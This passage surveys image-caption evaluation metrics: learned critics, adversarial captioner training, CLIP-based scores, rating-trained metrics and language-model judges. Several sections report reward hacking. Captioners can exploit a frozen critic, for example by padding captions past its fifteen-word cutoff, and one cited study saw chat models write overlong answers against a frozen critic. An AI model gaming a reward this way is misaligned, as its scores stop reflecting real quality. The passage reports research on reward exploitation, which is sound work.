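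Cui and colleagues used ResNet-152, an image recognition network that they kept fixed, to turn the image into 2,048 numbers. An LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, turns the candidate caption into 512 numbers. The critic can also take a reference caption, which passes through the same LSTM. Giving the critic the image clearly improved its accuracy, but adding a reference as well made little difference.

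The critic then has to combine the image with the caption. The simplest way is to join the two lists of numbers, x for the image and y for the caption, and apply a linear classifier:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=u\cdot x+v\cdot y+b$$

A linear critic can't work as a caption metric, because for any one image the difference between two captions' values is $v\cdot(y_1-y_2)$, which does not depend on the image x. If the critic prefers "A plane flying over a mountain" to "A kite flying over a beach" for the plane photograph, it will also prefer the plane caption for a photograph of a kite on a beach. In practice, the linear critic that Cui and colleagues trained gave high scores to human captions of the wrong image, even after training on examples of that mistake.

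They describe two solutions, which worked about equally well. One adds a hidden layer between the joined list and the classifier, so that the effect of a caption can depend on the image. The other, compact bilinear pooling, multiplies every number describing the context (the image and the reference) by every number describing the candidate. A standard approximation reduces the resulting half a million or so products to 8,192 numbers.

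Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over N captions:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(\text{correct label for caption }n)$$

If the critic gives a caption a 0.9 probability of being written by a human, the loss is 0.11 when a human wrote it and 2.30 when a machine did.

### Captions damaged on purpose

The critic can lower this loss without learning what makes a caption good, by using any difference that helps it tell human captions from machine captions. Vocabulary is an easy one to use, because people use many more rare words than captioning models do. A critic trained only on human and machine captions tended to classify a string of random words as human because so many of the words were rare.

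Cui and colleagues therefore added bad captions of their own making to the machine side. They used three corruptions, each with an adjustable strength γ between 0 and 100 percent:

- **Captions from similar images.** The image gets a human caption that belongs to another image, drawn from the γ percent of images most similar to it.
- **Shuffled words.** γ percent of the words in a human caption, and at least two, change places.
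- **Random words.** Random words from the vocabulary replace γ percent of the words in a human caption, and again at least two.

Shuffling can leave a caption grammatical but absurd. For example, swapping two words in one of the references for the plane photograph gives "A mountain emitting smoke stream flying over a plane". Half of the critic's training examples are human captions with the right image. The other half is split equally among the captioner's ordinary output, corrupted captions, and captions that the captioner samples at random word by word, which are included because their vocabulary is more varied.

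To measure robustness, Cui and colleagues corrupt human captions more and more heavily and plot the metric's average score against γ. They rescale the scores so that undamaged captions get 1, then take the area under the curve:

$$R=\int_0^1 s(\gamma)\,d\gamma$$

A smaller area is better. If a metric's score falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as γ rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25, the area is about 0.34. If the score instead falls to 0.9 at the first step and stays there as more words are scrambled, the area is about 0.91.

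The paper's main finding is that a critic can become more accurate at telling human captions from machine captions while becoming a worse metric. A critic trained without the corrupted captions separated the two more accurately than one trained with them, but it also gave high scores to human captions of the wrong image, shuffled captions and captions full of random words. It had learned to classify captions by origin, largely without using the image. A nonlinear critic trained with the corrupted captions beat all the rule-based metrics on shuffled and random words. It was "reasonably robust" to captions from similar images, which CIDEr and SPICE also handle well.

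The robustness test is less demanding than it looks, because the critic was trained on the same three kinds of damage that the test measures. It shows that a critic can learn to penalise a fault that somebody has anticipated, but it provides little evidence about other faults. Rule-based metrics are harder to correct for a known fault, which is the paper's main argument for a learned metric.

### Agreement with people

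Cui and colleagues compared their critic with the older metrics on twelve of the 2015 challenge entries, using the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the judges' answers.

| Question | Critic | Critic without corruptions | SPICE | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: as good as or better than a person's caption | 0.939 | 0.821 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.438 |
| M2: passes for human writing | 0.949 | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
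| M3: correctness | 0.720 | 0.430 | 0.871 | 0.808 | 0.763 |
| M4: amount of detail | 0.626 | 0.844 | 0.250 | 0.085 | −0.149 |
| M5: similar to a human description | 0.867 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 0.685 | 0.559 |

The critic's lead on M1 and M2 is large but probably inflated. The p-values printed with these correlations fit thirteen data points, not twelve, so the human captions, the outlier on M1, were probably the thirteenth. A critic trained to give human captions high scores will almost always rank them first, so some of its 0.939 correlation comes from how it was trained. The sample is also tiny, and the usual approximation gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.80 to 0.98 for the critic and 0.36 to 0.92 for SPICE.

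The correctness results are more worrying because the critic does worse than SPICE, METEOR and CIDEr. Without the corruptions, it does worse than even BLEU-4, which scores 0.459. On detail, however, the critic without corruptions does best of all. Both results make sense if the critic mainly detects a human writing style. People write more detailed captions with rarer words than the 2015 captioning systems did, and a classifier can detect this without checking whether the details are true.

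On single captions, the critic's scores have a Kendall's tau of 0.466 with the expert ratings in Flickr8K, a negligible difference from 0.456 for SPICE. The gap is larger on a second set of Flickr8K ratings, where crowd workers only marked whether a caption fits the image. There the critic's tau is 0.295, compared with 0.264 for CIDEr and 0.252 for SPICE.

But these caption-level results come from a different critic. People wrote all the captions in Flickr8K, so telling human captions from machine captions is of no use there, and Cui and colleagues trained this version with mismatched human captions as its only negatives. The results support training a critic to judge whether a caption matches an image. That is a good idea, but the system-level results rest on a different one, training a critic to tell human captions from machine captions.

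### A new critic for every captioner

Human authorship is an imperfect proxy for caption quality, because some human captions are careless and some machine captions are good. Most of the captions from Google's 2015 captioner were also copies of training captions, so a critic trained on its output is trained to label many human-written sentences as machine-made.

A further difficulty is that each captioner is scored by its own critics, trained on its own output. Cui and colleagues split a captioner's captions into two halves, train a critic on one half together with human captions, and use it to score the other half. Then they swap the halves and repeat. Contest organisers would fix the critics' design and number of training steps in advance, but the trained critics would still differ from one entry to the next.

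So the scores come from different functions. Suppose people write a certain caption for an image with probability $p_h(c)$ and the captioner writes it with probability $p_m(c)$. Leaving the corruptions aside, a perfect critic trained on equal numbers of both would give the caption the score

$$\frac{p_h(c)}{p_h(c)+p_m(c)}$$

A good caption that 2 percent of people would write for an image scores 0.50 if the captioner also writes it 2 percent of the time, but 0.04 if the captioner writes it half the time. The critic measures how recognisable a captioner's habits are. Sentence quality affects the score only to the extent that people write good sentences more often than the captioner does.

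*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for critics that compare pairs of texts. The optimal critic's score is $\log(p_h/p_m)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Changing the negative texts changes the reward and can change which of two texts scores higher.

Retraining also makes the metric inconvenient to use. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, point out that it needs training and data augmentation and takes longer to run. It can't score a single caption from an unknown source the way it scored the challenge entries, and scores from different years are comparable only if the training procedure is identical.

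### The critic as a reward

To train a captioner on this metric, a researcher would have to freeze one critic and use its output as the reward. The table of correlations suggests that the captioner would learn to write in a more human style, with more detail and rarer words, and that the reward would penalize wrong details less than SPICE would.

A captioner could also exploit the critic in simpler ways. None of the three corruptions repeats a phrase or breaks off a sentence, the two faults that captioners had already learned from training on SPICE and CIDEr. The critic also cuts every caption after fifteen words. It would score only the first half of the thirty-word captions that Liu and colleagues got from training on SPICE, so a captioner could put anything in the second half.

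Cui and colleagues write that gameability is "definitely a concern" for both their metric and rule-based ones. They suggest training the captioner and the critic together, so that the critic keeps learning from the captioner's output. Two groups had already built captioners this way in 2017.

### Training the captioner and the critic together

The method comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which were first used to produce images. One network generates samples, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Dai, Fidler and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN*, applied this to captions. They trained a captioner on likelihood for 20 passes over the data and a critic for 5, and then repeated this loop:

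1. The captioner writes captions for a batch of images. It receives a random vector along with each image, so it can describe the same image in several ways.
2. The critic scores them, and a policy gradient raises the probability of the captions that score well. Each word gets its own reward, averaged over 16 completions of the sentence, much as in Liu and colleagues' training on SPICE.
3. The critic takes a training step on the captioner's newest output.

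The critic's score $r(I,S)$ for image I and sentence S is a dot product of image and sentence vectors, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. In the third step it is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\log r(I,S)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{captioner}}\log\big(1-r(I,S)\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other images}}\log\big(1-r(I,S)\big)$$

The last term covers human captions written for other images. It serves the same purpose as Cui and colleagues' mismatched captions. Without it, a captioner could get a high score from the critic with natural-sounding sentences unrelated to the image.

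*Speaking the Same Language* (Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2017) was published in the same month and describes a similar system. One of the two main differences is that it uses the Gumbel-softmax method instead of the policy gradient. The captioner still picks one word at each step, but backpropagation treats that pick as a smooth blend of all the words, so the critic's gradient can reach the captioner's parameters directly.

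Their critic also judges five captions of one image as a set. It compares each caption with the image and the captions with one another, so it can detect a captioner that produces five near-identical sentences. With a critic that looked at one caption at a time, the captioner's vocabulary shrank from 1,367 words to 812, because it needed only one safe caption per image. Researchers on GANs call this mode collapse. With sets of five, the vocabulary grew to 1,810 words. It reached 2,547 with an added loss term that matches the average distances in generated sets to those in human sets.

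### Lower scores and a larger vocabulary

Both captioners lost ground on the standard metrics. These are Dai and colleagues' results on COCO.

| Captions | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.849 | 0.211 |
| Captioner, likelihood training | 0.299 | 0.248 | 1.020 | 0.199 |
| Captioner, trained against a critic | 0.207 | 0.224 | 0.795 | 0.182 |

The adversarial captioner scores close to the human captions on BLEU-4 and CIDEr, as would be expected if it wrote like a person. But a captioner that simply got worse would also score lower, and on METEOR and SPICE the adversarial captioner scores below both the likelihood-trained captioner and the human captions. It is therefore unclear from these metrics whether its captions became more human or just worse.

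Adversarial training lowered the METEOR score of Shetty and colleagues' captioner from 0.272 to 0.239 and its SPICE score from 0.187 to 0.167. The SPICE score for counting more than tripled, from 0.025 to 0.080, and the score for sizes also rose, but the scores for colours, objects and relations fell. Over five captions per image, the captioner's vocabulary doubled from 1,085 words to 2,176, compared with 7,253 for people. The share of its top captions that did not occur in the training data rose from 34 to 69 percent, compared with 93 percent for people. The likelihood-trained captioner described four skiing photographs as "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope", while the adversarial one gave each its own caption, such as "a skier is making a turn on a course".

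Rohrbach and colleagues later checked the same captioner for invented objects. Training with the critic lowered the share of captions containing at least one from 10.7 to 8.2 percent, but it also lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. Their explanation is that people rarely mention things that aren't there, so an invented object is a strong clue that a machine wrote the caption. In captioners with attention, training on CIDEr had mostly made invented objects more common.

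CHAIR checks only objects, so its results don't establish that adversarial captions are more accurate in general. When Dai and colleagues reviewed their captioner's failures, the main problem was wrong details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of people. This is roughly what one would expect from a critic that rewards detail more reliably than correctness. Some captions were also garbled, including "some people dressed in costume and cups".

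Captioners may not need a critic to gain variety. Wang and Chan had several captioners write ten captions for each image and measured how much the ten differed by computing CIDEr between every pair. Dai and colleagues' captioner was among the closest to people on variety and accuracy together. But an ordinary captioner trained on a weighted sum of the likelihood loss and the CIDEr reward did about as well and was much simpler to train.

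### What people preferred

Dai and colleagues showed 30 people images, each with two captions, and asked which caption was better, collecting about 3,000 answers. The adversarial captioner beat the likelihood-trained one in 61 percent of comparisons, even though its CIDEr score had fallen by more than a fifth. Against human captions, it won 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the likelihood-trained captioner.

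Shetty and colleagues found a much smaller preference for adversarial captions. On 482 images, a majority of five judges preferred the adversarial caption in 36.9 percent of cases and the baseline in 34.8 percent. This difference of about ten images could easily be due to chance. However, they asked specifically about correctness and relevance, while Dai and colleagues asked only which caption was better. The two results are consistent if adversarial training makes captions more natural without making them more accurate.

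The most useful comparison is from IBM, where self-critical training began. *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2018) used self-critical training with a critic as the reward, alone or combined with CIDEr. The critic relates individual words to regions of the image before it computes a score. Five workers rated each caption from 1 to 5. Each row of the table is for an ensemble of four captioners.

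| Reward | CIDEr | Share of the vocabulary used | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training) | 105.8 | 8.4% | 3.22 |
| CIDEr | 118.9 | 5.0% | 3.30 |
| Critic | 102.6 | 9.9% | 3.40 |
| Critic and CIDEr | 115.1 | 7.0% | 3.44 |

Training on CIDEr improved the ratings a little, which is rare direct evidence that people notice a benefit. Training on the critic improved them more, even though it gave the lowest CIDEr score in the table, and combining the two improved them most.

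All of these differences are small on a five-point scale, and they depend on the critic. With a simpler critic like Dai and colleagues', the rating was 3.29, no better than with CIDEr alone. The combined reward's advantage also disappeared on photographs of objects in unusual places, where it scored 3.11 and CIDEr 3.10. *Improving Image Captioning with Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) also adds a critic to conventional reinforcement learning and reports gains on all the standard metrics. Later captioners have mostly used critics this way, to keep captions fluent while training mainly on another reward.

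### Why the training is hard

Adversarial training can fail in more ways than training on a fixed metric. Shetty and colleagues' captioner got stuck producing random strings of words unless they first trained it on likelihood. They also had to train the critic beforehand, and then update it five times for every update of the captioner. Whenever the critic's accuracy fell below 75 percent, they paused to train it further, because a weak critic gives the captioner useless feedback.

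Dognin and colleagues compared Gumbel methods, which pass the critic's gradients to the captioner, with self-critical training, which uses only the critic's score. Captioners trained with Gumbel methods often became unstable after about 15 passes over the data. Human raters gave two Gumbel ensembles scores of 3.14 and 3.24, about the same as likelihood training or worse. Self-critical training was more stable.

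Researchers who generated text without images had similar trouble. Caccia and Larochelle (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, argue that many papers had reported better sentences from GANs but ignored a loss of variety. A likelihood-trained model can make the same trade far more easily by lowering its temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely words and makes the text safer and less varied. When they varied the temperature, the likelihood-trained models beat the GANs at every balance between quality and variety. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) closed much of the gap, but its GAN matched or slightly beat likelihood training only on some measures.

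### A frozen critic and a moving one

Despite these problems, a critic that keeps learning has one great advantage as a reward. Suppose half of people describe the plane photograph as "A plane flying over a mountain" and half as "A mountain with a plane in the distance", but a captioner writes the first caption 90 percent of the time. The formula for a perfect critic gives these scores as the captioner changes.

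| How often the captioner puts the plane first | Score, plane first | Score, mountain first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 |

At the start, the mountain-first caption gets a higher reward, so training makes it more common. If the critic is retrained along with the captioner, the difference in reward shrinks as the captioner approaches the mix found in human captions, and reverses if the captioner overshoots. If the critic stays frozen at the top row, it keeps giving the mountain-first caption 0.83, and the captioner eventually produces only that caption. Its average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.83, although its output matches human captions less well than it did at the start and a retrained critic would give it only 0.33.

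The frozen critic in this example was exactly right about the captioner it was trained on, but training then changed the captioner. Better negatives or a bigger network would not help, because the critic had no blind spots to fix. Real critics also have blind spots, and freezing a critic leaves them uncorrected throughout training.

The clearest experiment on this used chat models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using as the reward a critic that learned to tell their answers from GPT-5-Chat's. When the critic was frozen, reward hacking set in after about 300 steps, and the small model began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the critic kept training alongside the small model, they saw no reward hacking over thousands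 of steps.

Dai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for captions. They trained a second critic to tell human captions from those of the likelihood-trained captioner, and never trained it on the adversarial captioner's output.

| Captions | Fixed critic, COCO | Updated critic, COCO | Fixed critic, Flickr30k | Updated critic, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.527 | 0.626 | 0.482 | 0.464 |
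| Likelihood training | 0.464 | 0.427 | 0.465 | 0.439 |
| Adversarial training | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.582 | 0.456 |

The fixed critic scores the adversarial captions level with human captions on COCO and far above them on Flickr30k. The adversarial captions are unlikely to be better than the human ones on Flickr30k, since their CIDEr there was 0.202, against 0.627 for human captions. The captioner had been trained only on a closely related critic, not on the fixed critic itself. The updated critic scores human captions highest on both datasets, but only narrowly on Flickr30k, and it had been trained to do so.

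A critic that keeps training alongside the captioner can forget old mistakes. If it trains only on the captioner's latest output, a mistake that has disappeared for a while drops out of its training data, and the captioner can start making it again. Ma and colleagues tested a remedy on chat models by filling half of each critic training batch with older outputs. The models did 1 to 2 percentage points better than with a critic trained only on new outputs. The critic also did worse than chance at recognising the model's latest answers only once, compared with six times without the older outputs.

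A critic that is still being trained also cannot serve as a metric. Dognin and colleagues tracked their critic's scores for the same 5,000 human captions over 40 passes of training, and the scores moved from the two ends of the scale into a cluster. A captioner's score under such a critic could therefore rise because the captions improved or only because the critic changed. Dognin and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare captioners using a critic that one of them was trained to score well on.

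Cui and colleagues' procedure avoids that last problem because it retrains the critic for each evaluation, which also makes its scores hard to compare. If a captioner had learned to exploit one frozen critic, it would be evaluated by a new critic trained on the same captions that had scored well with the old one.

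## Evaluators built on pretrained models and on human ratings

A critic like the one Cui and colleagues built must be retrained for every captioner it scores. From 2021, researchers based metrics on large models already trained on web data to match text with images. Such a model can score any caption against the image without further training. It needs no reference captions, which are expensive to collect, and it can credit a true detail that no reference writer mentioned. Later metrics added training on human ratings, and since 2023 researchers have also asked large language models to grade captions directly.

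### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and the texts that came with them. One of CLIP's networks turns an image into a vector v of 512 numbers, and another turns a text into a vector c of the same length. The score is

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\,\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big)$$

Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, so the floor at zero did not affect their scores. The cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying them by 2.5 spreads them over the range from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75. Scoring ran at about 4,000 captions a minute on one consumer graphics card.

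The vectors are comparable because of CLIP's contrastive training. Each training step takes a batch of N images $v_i$ with their texts $t_i$. It pulls every image towards its own text and away from the other texts, and every text towards its own image and away from the other images:

$$L(V,T)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\kappa}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\kappa}}\right]$$

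Here κ is a small constant that sharpens the differences between cosines.

When references are available, RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the cosine similarity between the candidate and the most similar reference. A caption with a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a best reference cosine of 0.85 gets 0.80.

On Flickr8K-Expert, CLIPScore used no references and had a Kendall's tau of 0.512 with the expert ratings, well above CIDEr and SPICE with four or five references. RefCLIPScore reached 0.530.

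CLIP might have seen the test images during training, so Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. Two captioners, one of them a commercial system from Microsoft, described each photograph. In 86 percent of cases, CLIPScore picked the caption that most of the three judges preferred. However, the judges preferred Microsoft's caption 81 percent of the time, so always choosing it would have done nearly as well.

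CLIPScore is less useful when a good caption says more than the picture shows. On captions for news photographs, its scores matched people's preferences on 65 percent of caption pairs, compared with 93 percent for METEOR. For a picture of a dining room, people preferred the caption that named the Junior League of New York, a detail nobody could verify from the image. On descriptions that Twitter users attach to images for blind readers, CLIPScore did much better than the reference-based metrics, but those metrics had only the tweet's text as a reference.

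### Damaged captions and generated ones

CLIP's training contrasts each text with texts about other images, and few of those resemble the mistakes a captioner makes. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, trained a metric on such mistakes. They looked at 100 of the worst-rated captions in each of two sets, Composite and Flickr8K, and found wrong keywords, captions unrelated to the image and broken grammar. They then made bad captions from COCO's references in four ways:

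- They replaced 30 percent of the words, choosing only nouns, verbs and adjectives, with others of the same part of speech.
- They took a caption from another image, half the time a similar one.
- They repeated or deleted words at random.
- They shuffled the word order.

UMIC starts from UNITER, a network that processes image regions and words together and has already learned to judge whether a text matches an image. For a good caption X and a damaged caption $\hat X$ of image I, training minimises

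$$\max\big(0,\;0.2-(S(I,X)-S(I,\hat X))\big)$$

If the good caption scores 0.8 and the damaged one 0.7, the loss is 0.1. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. Cui and colleagues had damaged captions in similar ways, but they also trained their critic on captioning models' output, so it could learn to recognise the style of that output. UMIC avoids this problem because it is trained without machine-generated captions.

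Training on damaged captions raised UMIC's tau from 0.431 to 0.468 on Flickr8K, but only from 0.554 to 0.561 on Composite. Neither set contains many scrambled or stuttering captions, so correlations on them can't measure much of what this training adds. The controlled tests described below show a much larger effect.

Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, added good examples instead of bad ones. Web texts are often poor captions, and clean collections such as COCO are small. Their metric, PAC-S, starts from CLIP and retrains only the last layer of each network on COCO. A captioner writes an extra caption for every image, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes an extra picture for every human caption. If V and T are the real images and captions and V′ and T′ the generated ones, the loss is

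$$L=L(V,T)+0.05\,L(V',T)+0.1\,L(V,T')$$

The score is twice the cosine, again with a floor at zero, and RefPAC-S adds references in the same way as RefCLIPScore.

PAC-S reached 0.543 on Flickr8K-Expert, about three points above CLIPScore. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated pairs, because PAC-S also trains on COCO's real pairs. The low weights on the generated pairs suggest that the real ones account for much of the gain. A larger open version of CLIP helps about as much, raising CLIPScore to 0.545 without any retraining and PAC-S to 0.557.

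Sarto and colleagues also scored eight captioners and a set of human captions on COCO's test images. CIDEr ranked the human captions last, with a score of 87.6 compared with 97.2 for the weakest captioner. CLIPScore and PAC-S ranked them second, just behind VinVL, the strongest captioner in the comparison. This second ranking is much more plausible, although nobody rated these captions to check it.

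### Learning from human ratings

A metric can also learn directly from human ratings. It can learn to detect any fault that raters notice, including faults its designers never thought of, but only in the kinds of captions that people have rated.

In *Polos*, Wada, Kaneda and colleagues (2024) introduced Polaris, a dataset of 131,020 caption judgements from 550 people, about ten times as many judgements as the largest earlier dataset. The captions came from ten captioning models, old and new. An average of eight people rated each caption, giving it a single score from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance and detail. The researchers then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

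Polos takes the image, the candidate and the references. CLIP supplies a vector for each of them, and RoBERTa, a language model tuned for comparing sentences, supplies a second vector for each text. Polos then compares vectors in pairs with

$$F(a,b)=\big[\,a;\;b;\;|a-b|;\;a\odot b\,\big]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and the semicolons join everything into one long list. It applies F to the candidate and a reference in CLIP's vectors, to the candidate and the image, and to the candidate and the reference in RoBERTa's vectors. A small network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and Polos keeps the highest score over the references. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the human rating.

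For vectors of length 1, the entries of $a\odot b$ add up to the cosine. CLIPScore uses the cosine, so it gives every entry the same weight, while Polos can learn which entries matter to people. When Wada and colleagues removed the differences and products from F, tau on Composite fell from 0.576 to 0.393.

Removing the image lowered Polos's results by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on the three test sets Wada and colleagues used. They call the image's role pivotal, but these small drops suggest that Polos mostly compares the candidate caption with the references. Polos also overrates captions that leave things out. For an image of a box holding a teddy bear and various other items, people rated the caption "a brown teddy bear sitting in a cardboard box" 0.50, while Polos gave it 0.79.

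Hirano and colleagues' larger set of judgements from 2025 continues this approach.

### Asking a language model for a score

A judge model needs no training on captions. *CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) prompted a language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the candidate and reference captions described the same image. The prompt specified a fixed format for the number and a reason, and a short program extracted the number. Occasionally the model replied that it could not see images or garbled the format, and the program prompted it again.

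CLAIR's model receives only text, which leads to mistakes when the candidate caption adds a detail that the references lack. One photograph shows a person standing on a rocky mountain with raised arms, and the candidate calls the person a skier. CLAIR gave the caption 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, noting that the references did not mention a skier.

In *FLEUR*, Lee, Park and Kang (2024) gave the image itself to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and the same caption scored 0.27. Their prompt asks for a number from 0.0 to 1.0, defining 0.0 as a caption that does not describe the image at all and 1.0 as one that describes it accurately and clearly.

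LLaVA tends to write the same few numbers, so many captions tie. FLEUR therefore uses the probabilities behind the digits. If $p_k$ is the probability of digit k in the first decimal place and $q_k$ its probability in the second, then

$$\mathrm{FLEUR}=0.1\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,p_k+0.01\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,q_k$$

Suppose LLaVA writes "0.85" for two captions. FLEUR can still separate them because it weights each possible digit by its probability. For the first caption, the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 in the first decimal place are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for the second they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the second digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, the scores are 0.855 and 0.815. FLEUR can also give a reason, but LLaVA writes it in reply to a second prompt, after the score, so it may have little to do with how LLaVA arrived at the score.

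Judges are expensive compared with CLIPScore. At 2023 prices, CLAIR cost $0.0067 per caption with GPT-4 and $0.00033 with GPT-3.5, or about $34 and $1.65 for 5,000 captions. Chan and colleagues say the cost limits its use as a reward, since training requires scoring far more captions than testing does. They also warn that companies can change or withdraw the models behind CLAIR at any time, which would make old and new scores incomparable.

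### Agreement on the standard sets

The table lists results on the standard sets. The Flickr8K-CF column uses crowd workers' yes-or-no judgements of whether a caption fits its image.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Flickr8K-Expert (tau-c) | Flickr8K-CF (tau-b) | Composite (tau-c) | PASCAL-50S (pairs right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | references | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.377 | 79.6%* |
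| SPICE | references | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.403 | 78.7%* |
| CLIPScore | image | 0.512 | 0.344 | 0.538 | 80.7% |
| RefCLIPScore | image and references | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.554 | 83.1%* |
| UMIC† | image | 0.468 | 0.301 | 0.561 | 85.1% |
| PAC-S | image | 0.543 | 0.360 | 0.557 | 82.4% |
| RefPAC-S | image and references | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.573 | 84.7%* |
| Polos | image and references | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.576 | 86.5%* |
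| CLAIR (GPT-3.5) | references | 0.483 | – | 0.610 | 78.7%* |
| FLEUR | image | 0.530 | 0.386 | 0.635 | 83.2% |
| RefFLEUR | image and references | 0.519 | 0.388 | 0.642 | 85.5%* |

Unmarked figures are comparable within a column but not across columns. Figures with an asterisk depend on which five of the 48 references the researchers drew, so small gaps between them mean little. UMIC has a dagger because the setup in its paper gave the older metrics somewhat different scores from those in the table.

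CLAIR's score depends heavily on how tau is calculated. The CLAIR paper (Chan and colleagues) reported a tau of 0.616 on Flickr8K-Expert, which would put it far ahead of all other metrics. The FLEUR paper (Lee and colleagues) recalculated tau from CLAIR's published scores, using the same method as for the other metrics, and got 0.483, below CLIPScore.

On Flickr8K-Expert, metrics trained in very different ways score between 0.51 and 0.56, while agreement between experts is about 0.73. Polos beats RefPAC-S by at most 0.005 on the three sets of ratings, a small gain from training on 131,000 human judgements. The judge models lead clearly only on Composite.

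CLIPScore has a large lead over CIDEr on the older sets but not on the newer captions in Polaris, where its tau is 0.523 against CIDEr's 0.521. RefPAC-S gets 0.560 and Polos 0.578, though Polos was trained on other ratings from the same collection.

### Long captions

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, but vision-language models now write descriptions of more than 100 words. In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 judgements from 1,020 people on long captions by ten models. Raters gave separate scores for descriptiveness (how much of the image the caption covers), relevance (whether its content is right) and fluency.

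They then trained an evaluator, VELA, to predict all three. A language model with 3 billion parameters processes the candidate and the references in a single pass, and VELA uses its internal vectors without generating text. VELA also compares the candidate with the image, as Polos does, by taking differences and products of their vectors from Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts. A final layer converts the results from both models into three scores, and training again minimises squared error.

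Matsuda and colleagues compared VELA with other evaluators, including GPT-4o with their own prompt and G-VEval, an earlier metric that also prompts GPT-4o. The table gives tau-c on their two test sets.

| Evaluator | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency | Time per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.186 / 0.225 | 0.255 / 0.245 | 0.03 s |
| Polos | 0.285 / 0.411 | 0.181 / 0.224 | 0.306 / 0.200 | 0.03 s |
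| FLEUR | 0.173 / 0.126 | 0.026 / 0.106 | 0.005 / −0.031 | 1.3 s |
| G-VEval | 0.283 / 0.381 | 0.225 / 0.222 | 0.182 / 0.192 | 1.8 s |
| GPT-4o, no references | 0.541 / 0.436 | 0.368 / 0.373 | 0.209 / 0.252 | 1.9 s |
| VELA | 0.564 / 0.540 | 0.400 / 0.523 | 0.574 / 0.390 | 0.26 s |
| Individual people | 0.561 / 0.489 | 0.466 / 0.526 | 0.245 / 0.244 | – |

FLEUR, one of the best metrics on Composite, is close to useless here. The two GPT-4o rows use the same model but differ greatly, so the prompt matters a lot.

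Matsuda and colleagues call VELA's performance superhuman. The human baseline comes from only six people, three for each test set, who predicted other people's ratings. They predicted fluency ratings poorly, which suggests that raters disagree about what fluent writing is. Unlike the other evaluators, VELA had trained on thousands of ratings from the same project, of captions by the same ten models. It could have learned these raters' habits, and perhaps which model's style they liked, without being a better judge of captions than a person.

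In the printed examples, GPT-4o's errors are mostly scores that are too high. One caption mentioned a bench and two parked cars that were not in the image. People gave it 0.47 for relevance and VELA gave it 0.46, while GPT-4o gave it 0.9.

### Which evaluators track human preference on detailed captions

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *CapArena* that people could not grade detailed captions consistently from 1 to 5, because most such captions cover the main content. They had graduate students compare captions in pairs instead. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the students made 6,522 choices between descriptions by 14 vision-language models and by people. Their instructions were to penalise invented objects strictly and, when two captions were about equally good, to mark down one that was noticeably too long. In the resulting ranking, the best models, such as GPT-4o, matched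 or beat the human writers.

They then replaced the students' choices with each evaluator's. The middle columns of the table show how often the evaluator and the students agreed on a pair (first wins, second wins or tie). The hardest pairs compare models of similar rank. The last column shows the Spearman correlation between the evaluator's ranking of the models and the human ranking.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Hardest pairs | Ranking of models |
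|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 35.5% | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 38.7% | −0.279 |
| FLEUR | 45.8% | 41.4% | 0.393 |
| Polos | 47.9% | 46.2% | 0.420 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 53.0% | 0.785 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 52.1% | 0.710 |
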